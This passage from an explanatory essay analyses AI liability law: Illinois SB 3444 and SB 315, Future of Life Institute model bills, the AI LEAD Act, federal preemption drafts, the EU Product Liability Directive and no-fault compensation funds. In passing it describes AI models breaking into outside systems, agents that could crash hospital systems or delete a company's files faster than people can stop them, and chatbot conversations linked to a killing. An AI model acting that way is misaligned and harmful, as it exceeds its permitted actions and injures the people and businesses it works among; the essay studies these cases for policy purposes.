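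### Support, opposition and what Illinois passed

OpenAI supported the bill. Quartz (2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Jamie Radice as saying that such approaches reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Caitlin Niedermeyer testified for the company against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and called for a federal framework. Avoiding a patchwork is a good reason to accept paperwork from other states but a poor reason for the shield, because a developer with immunity in Illinois would still face ordinary claims in Indiana.

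Anthropic opposed the bill, though its own models would presumably have qualified. In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, Munis (2026) quotes the company's Cesar Fernandez calling the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which would require developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection and would set up an incident reporting system. It would also make a developer liable if its model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress, which, at least for children, is close to the opposite of comment k.

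Two law professors criticised SB 3444 in the same article. Anat Lior said that fault typically doesn't matter when a company does something highly dangerous, so requiring intent or recklessness holds developers to a very low standard. Weil called the bill "pretty indefensible".

The Illinois Senate extended the bill's deadlines several times, then sent it back to the Assignments committee on May 22, 2026, according to the legislature's page on *SB3444*. Another AI safety bill, *SB3312*, went back on the same day under the same rule, so this looks more like a missed deadline than a rejection of the liability shield. SB 3444 doesn't appear to have moved since, and it will lapse when the current legislature's term ends in January 2027.

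Illinois passed a different bill, SB 315, a week later. Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that the bill resembles laws in California and New York and that the governor signed it in July. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and makes the largest developers report on the risk that their models could help with weapons or cyberattacks. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, it includes civil penalties and whistleblower protections but creates no private right to sue. An injured person would therefore still rely on ordinary tort law, but could use what the developer had published as evidence of the dangers it knew about.

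California has gone further in providing for outside checks on developers' work. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the state recently enacted SB 813, under which a state agency will designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models. These assessments could give courts some of the outside evidence they would need to decide whether a remaining risk was known and reasonable.

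### The Future of Life Institute's model bills

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that works on extreme risks, published two bills for state legislators to copy. The first, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would settle a question that the *Garcia* order only partly answered, by treating a frontier model and its outputs as products even when the developer supplies the model as a service. A court could no longer separate defects in an app from the ideas the app expresses, as Judge Conway did. Developers could still argue that the outputs are constitutionally protected speech, because a state law can't override the Constitution.

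Plaintiffs would still have to show a defect under the state's existing tests. The court would also consider whether a person could realistically have understood and stopped what the model was doing, whether the developer had reasonable safeguards, and how well it had tested the model before release.

The bill doesn't mention comment k, so a developer could presumably still raise it. But the bill weakens the comment's central idea. A court would have to consider the state of the art, but a developer that matched it could still lose if its model fell short on the listed factors. Suppose an agent deletes a company's files faster than any employee could react. The developer might prove that there was no better way to supervise such agents, and the plaintiff could answer that the developer should not have sold an agent that people couldn't stop in time.

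The rules on evidence address developers' incentive not to look for dangers. A developer would have to keep test results, logs and incident reports for six years, and a court could hold missing records against it. Refusing to test wouldn't protect the developer either, because poor testing is one of the factors.

Developers, distributors and deployers that contributed to the harm could each owe the victim the full amount, and would then divide the cost among themselves. A developer couldn't use a contract to make the start-up behind the homework tutor pay the developer's share. The developer could escape liability by proving that someone else had substantially altered the model. But this exception wouldn't cover changes that the developer should have known its release would enable, so it would rarely help a company that published a model's weights if users then removed the safeguards.

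The second bill, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, classifies the training and release of frontier models as abnormally dangerous, like blasting, and makes developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Two of its thresholds, 100 deaths and $1 billion of property damage, nearly match those in SB 3444. It also covers substantial injuries to 500 people and significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Unlike SB 3444, it expressly adds up deaths, injuries and property damage over 12 months, so 100 deaths linked to separate conversations could meet the threshold.

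One of the bill's findings is that reasonable care can't eliminate the risk. Under comment k, that would be part of the developer's defence. Developers that publish weights would be liable for all reasonably foreseeable catastrophes in the following five years, including those involving models that others derived from theirs. Businesses that merely use or build on a model would not be liable under the bill, though other laws would still apply to them.

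The bill's strict liability would give solvent developers the strongest financial reason to invest in safety, including in research that courts can't evaluate. But the bill doesn't require insurance or minimum assets. In the worked example, a developer with assets of about a third of the possible loss bought the main safeguard under negligence but not under strict liability. The bill preserves negligence claims, but that wouldn't solve the problem, because a developer that met the court's standard of care would still be strictly liable and so would gain nothing by meeting it.

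### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let injured people sue AI developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, or a product that was defective and unreasonably dangerous.

A claimant who alleges careless design must generally prove that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger. A developer whose model had no safer alternative would therefore usually defeat such a claim without comment k. This is better for developers than the rule in Idaho and Arkansas, where the seller has to prove that no alternative existed. But the claimant wouldn't need to prove an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The claimant could also ask the court to infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause, which resembles the malfunction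 rule that Ramakrishnan and Geistfeld favour.

The strict liability claim is harder to interpret. The bill makes a developer liable for a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" even if it "exercised all possible care", and both phrases come almost unchanged from section 402A. The bill requires an alternative design only for claims about careless design, and it doesn't define a defect for strict liability. A judge would probably look for a definition in decades of decisions on section 402A, including those that apply comment k. So the bill might bring the comment into federal law without mentioning it, much as the Vaccine Act borrowed "unavoidable" and left courts to dispute its meaning.

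The bill is much clearer about misuse. Strict liability would cover harm from a product that someone "used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner", so developers couldn't limit their liability to intended uses. Harm includes financial loss and emotional distress, which negligence law often doesn't compensate. Covering these losses could help a customer cheated by a company's AI sales agent.

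The bill also lets the deployer be held liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. This gives victims another source of money and businesses a reason to avoid financially weak developers. But the homework tutor's owner would probably have much less money than a frontier developer, so the rule would help little after a catastrophe.

The AI LEAD Act would override state law only where the two conflict, as Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains. The bill would also cover harm that happened before it passed if the victim sued afterwards, which the law firm Barnes & Thornburg thinks could raise fairness and due process concerns. As of August 2026, PolicyRisk's legislative tracker, *AI LEAD Act*, listed the bill as introduced, with no further progress.

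### Senators' response to AI hacking

Hawley returned to the subject after AI models broke into outside systems in 2026. At a Senate hearing on September 30, he called AI agents "a product" and said that whoever makes one recklessly should be responsible if it crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that his plan would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and would clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to both. He and Senator Chris Murphy have introduced the bill, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026).

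Illinois's SB 3444 also uses recklessness as its test, but would make it the least that a victim must prove. Hawley's bill would create liability for recklessness, and a hospital could presumably still sue for ordinary negligence under state law. If so, the civil part of his plan might add little, because a hospital that can prove recklessness can usually prove negligence too.

Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at the hearing, went further and urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. He also warned that hacking laws can be hard to apply because they require proof of intent, a standard written for people. Most Republicans on the subcommittee gave more weight to staying ahead of China.

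A week later Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Comment k fits these third parties worst. They include a hospital that is hacked and Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her after his conversations with ChatGPT.

### Federal drafts that would override state law

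Congress could override much of this state legislation. In June 2026, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released a draft of the Great American AI Act (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). It would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (quoted in Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*).

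On that wording, SB 3444 and both model bills would probably be invalid. Ordinary negligence and product liability rules would have a better chance of surviving because they are not specific to AI. But a developer could argue that a verdict against it for how it trained a model is itself a state rule about AI development. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), holding that a ban on additional state "requirements" for certain medical devices also barred lawsuits over their design, although those devices, unlike AI models, had passed a demanding federal review.

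A Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). This resembles the bargain vaccine makers got, though victims would also need some source of compensation if they lost their state claims.

The Trump America AI Act, a draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March, also contains a duty of care. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) notes that the act would allow state laws that give more protection. None of these drafts appears to have become law.

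### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, treats software as a product and covers AI systems, including those that customers use over the internet. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, which Mr Justice Burton applied to infected blood. But a substantial update counts as a new release, so an older chatbot could come under the new rules after retraining.

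As before, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, and the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. Courts must now also consider how the product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. The existence of a better product doesn't by itself prove a defect, so a plaintiff couldn't win just by showing that a later model is better.

The directive makes it easier for claimants to prove a case. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary circumstances. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant has to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The manufacturer can try to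 rebut any of these presumptions.

In Europe, a manufacturer has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Henderson and Twerski found two kinds of danger in Prosser's wording, known and undiscoverable. This defence covers only the undiscoverable kind, while Colorado's test covers only the known kind. Language models are well known to invent facts, so the defence would be little help to a developer sued over an invented medical fact. The developer would have to argue instead that the model wasn't defective, perhaps because no reasonable user would expect it to be right every time.

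For a hosted model, the defence also depends on what anyone could have discovered after release, while the model was still under the manufacturer's control. Nor can a manufacturer escape liability by showing that the defect appeared later if the cause was its own update or its failure to supply an update needed for safety. These rules address the problem of changing models much more clearly than comment k does.

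EU countries had to write the new directive into national law by December 9. Under the old directive, Finland and Luxembourg did not allow the defence for undiscoverable defects, and Spain refused it for food and medicines. The new directive lets countries keep such exceptions. A developer could therefore have this defence in one country but not in another, even though the directive is supposed to harmonise the law.

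The hospital whose records an intruder has destroyed could not claim under the directive, because only individuals can claim and the directive excludes property and data used for professional purposes. The hospital would have to rely on national negligence law. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made AI negligence easier to prove. A patient who was physically injured because the hospital's systems failed might have a claim under the directive, and the intruder's involvement wouldn't reduce what the manufacturer owed.

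The directive also doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A researcher who publishes a model's weights for free may avoid liability, but a company that later builds them into its own product can be liable for that product.

The next table compares how the main texts deal with a developer that took reasonable care.

| Text | How the developer could still avoid strict liability | Are negligence claims possible? | Who pays the injured |
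|---|---|---|---|
| Comment k, strict reading | Prove that the danger was unavoidable and justified, and warn of it | Yes, on most readings | Nobody, if the defence succeeds |
| SB 3444 | Publish a protocol and report, and follow the protocol | No, for critical harms | The attacker or a deployer, if anyone |
| AI LEAD Act | Show that the product wasn't defective | Yes | The developer, or the deployer in its place |
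| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Show that the model wasn't defective or that someone substantially altered it | Yes | Developers, distributors and deployers |
| AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act | No general defence for catastrophic harm | Yes | Developers |
| EU directive | Show that the product wasn't defective or that the defect was undiscoverable | Yes, under national law | The manufacturer, or often the importer if it is outside the EU |

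None of these rules guarantees that the people in the last column can pay.

### No-fault compensation for AI

A no-fault fund could pay victims without a finding that the model was defective, so payment wouldn't depend on whether the danger was unavoidable. Tran's 2025 paper proposes such a scheme for regulatory sandboxes, programmes in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision. In Haykel's report for the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the "net" in the title is also a form of no-fault compensation.

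A sandbox is a sensible place to start. If a developer tests a medical assistant on 20,000 patients, the regulator knows who used it, when, and which version they had, and the developer can keep every conversation. A patient who followed bad advice would still have to show that it caused the injury, but wouldn't have to identify the model or explain what was wrong with its training. The developer could pay into the fund before the trial began, so that patients could still be compensated if it later went bankrupt.

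The trial would also measure the rate of harm among ordinary users, which a court applying comment k would badly need and which the existing incident reports can't provide. If six of the 20,000 patients were seriously injured, the developer could warn later users of that rate, and a court could weigh it against the benefits.

A fund that paid patients quickly but still let them sue for negligence would preserve more of the developer's reason to be careful than one that replaced those claims. If the fund did replace them, the developer's contributions would have to rise with the harm it caused to maintain that incentive. The EU's AI Act keeps companies in its regulatory sandboxes liable for damage to others, although it protects the companies from fines if they follow the agreed plan in good faith.

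A compensation scheme for frontier models on general sale would be much harder to run. The fund would have to decide whether a model had contributed to a suicide or a burglary, when millions of people would be using dozens of versions, some on their own computers. The fund could start with cases where the developer's logs record what the model did, such as an agent that deleted a customer's files. The hospital with an unidentified intruder could apply only if the fund accepted claims without proof of which model was responsible. Every developer would then be paying for harm that might not have involved AI.
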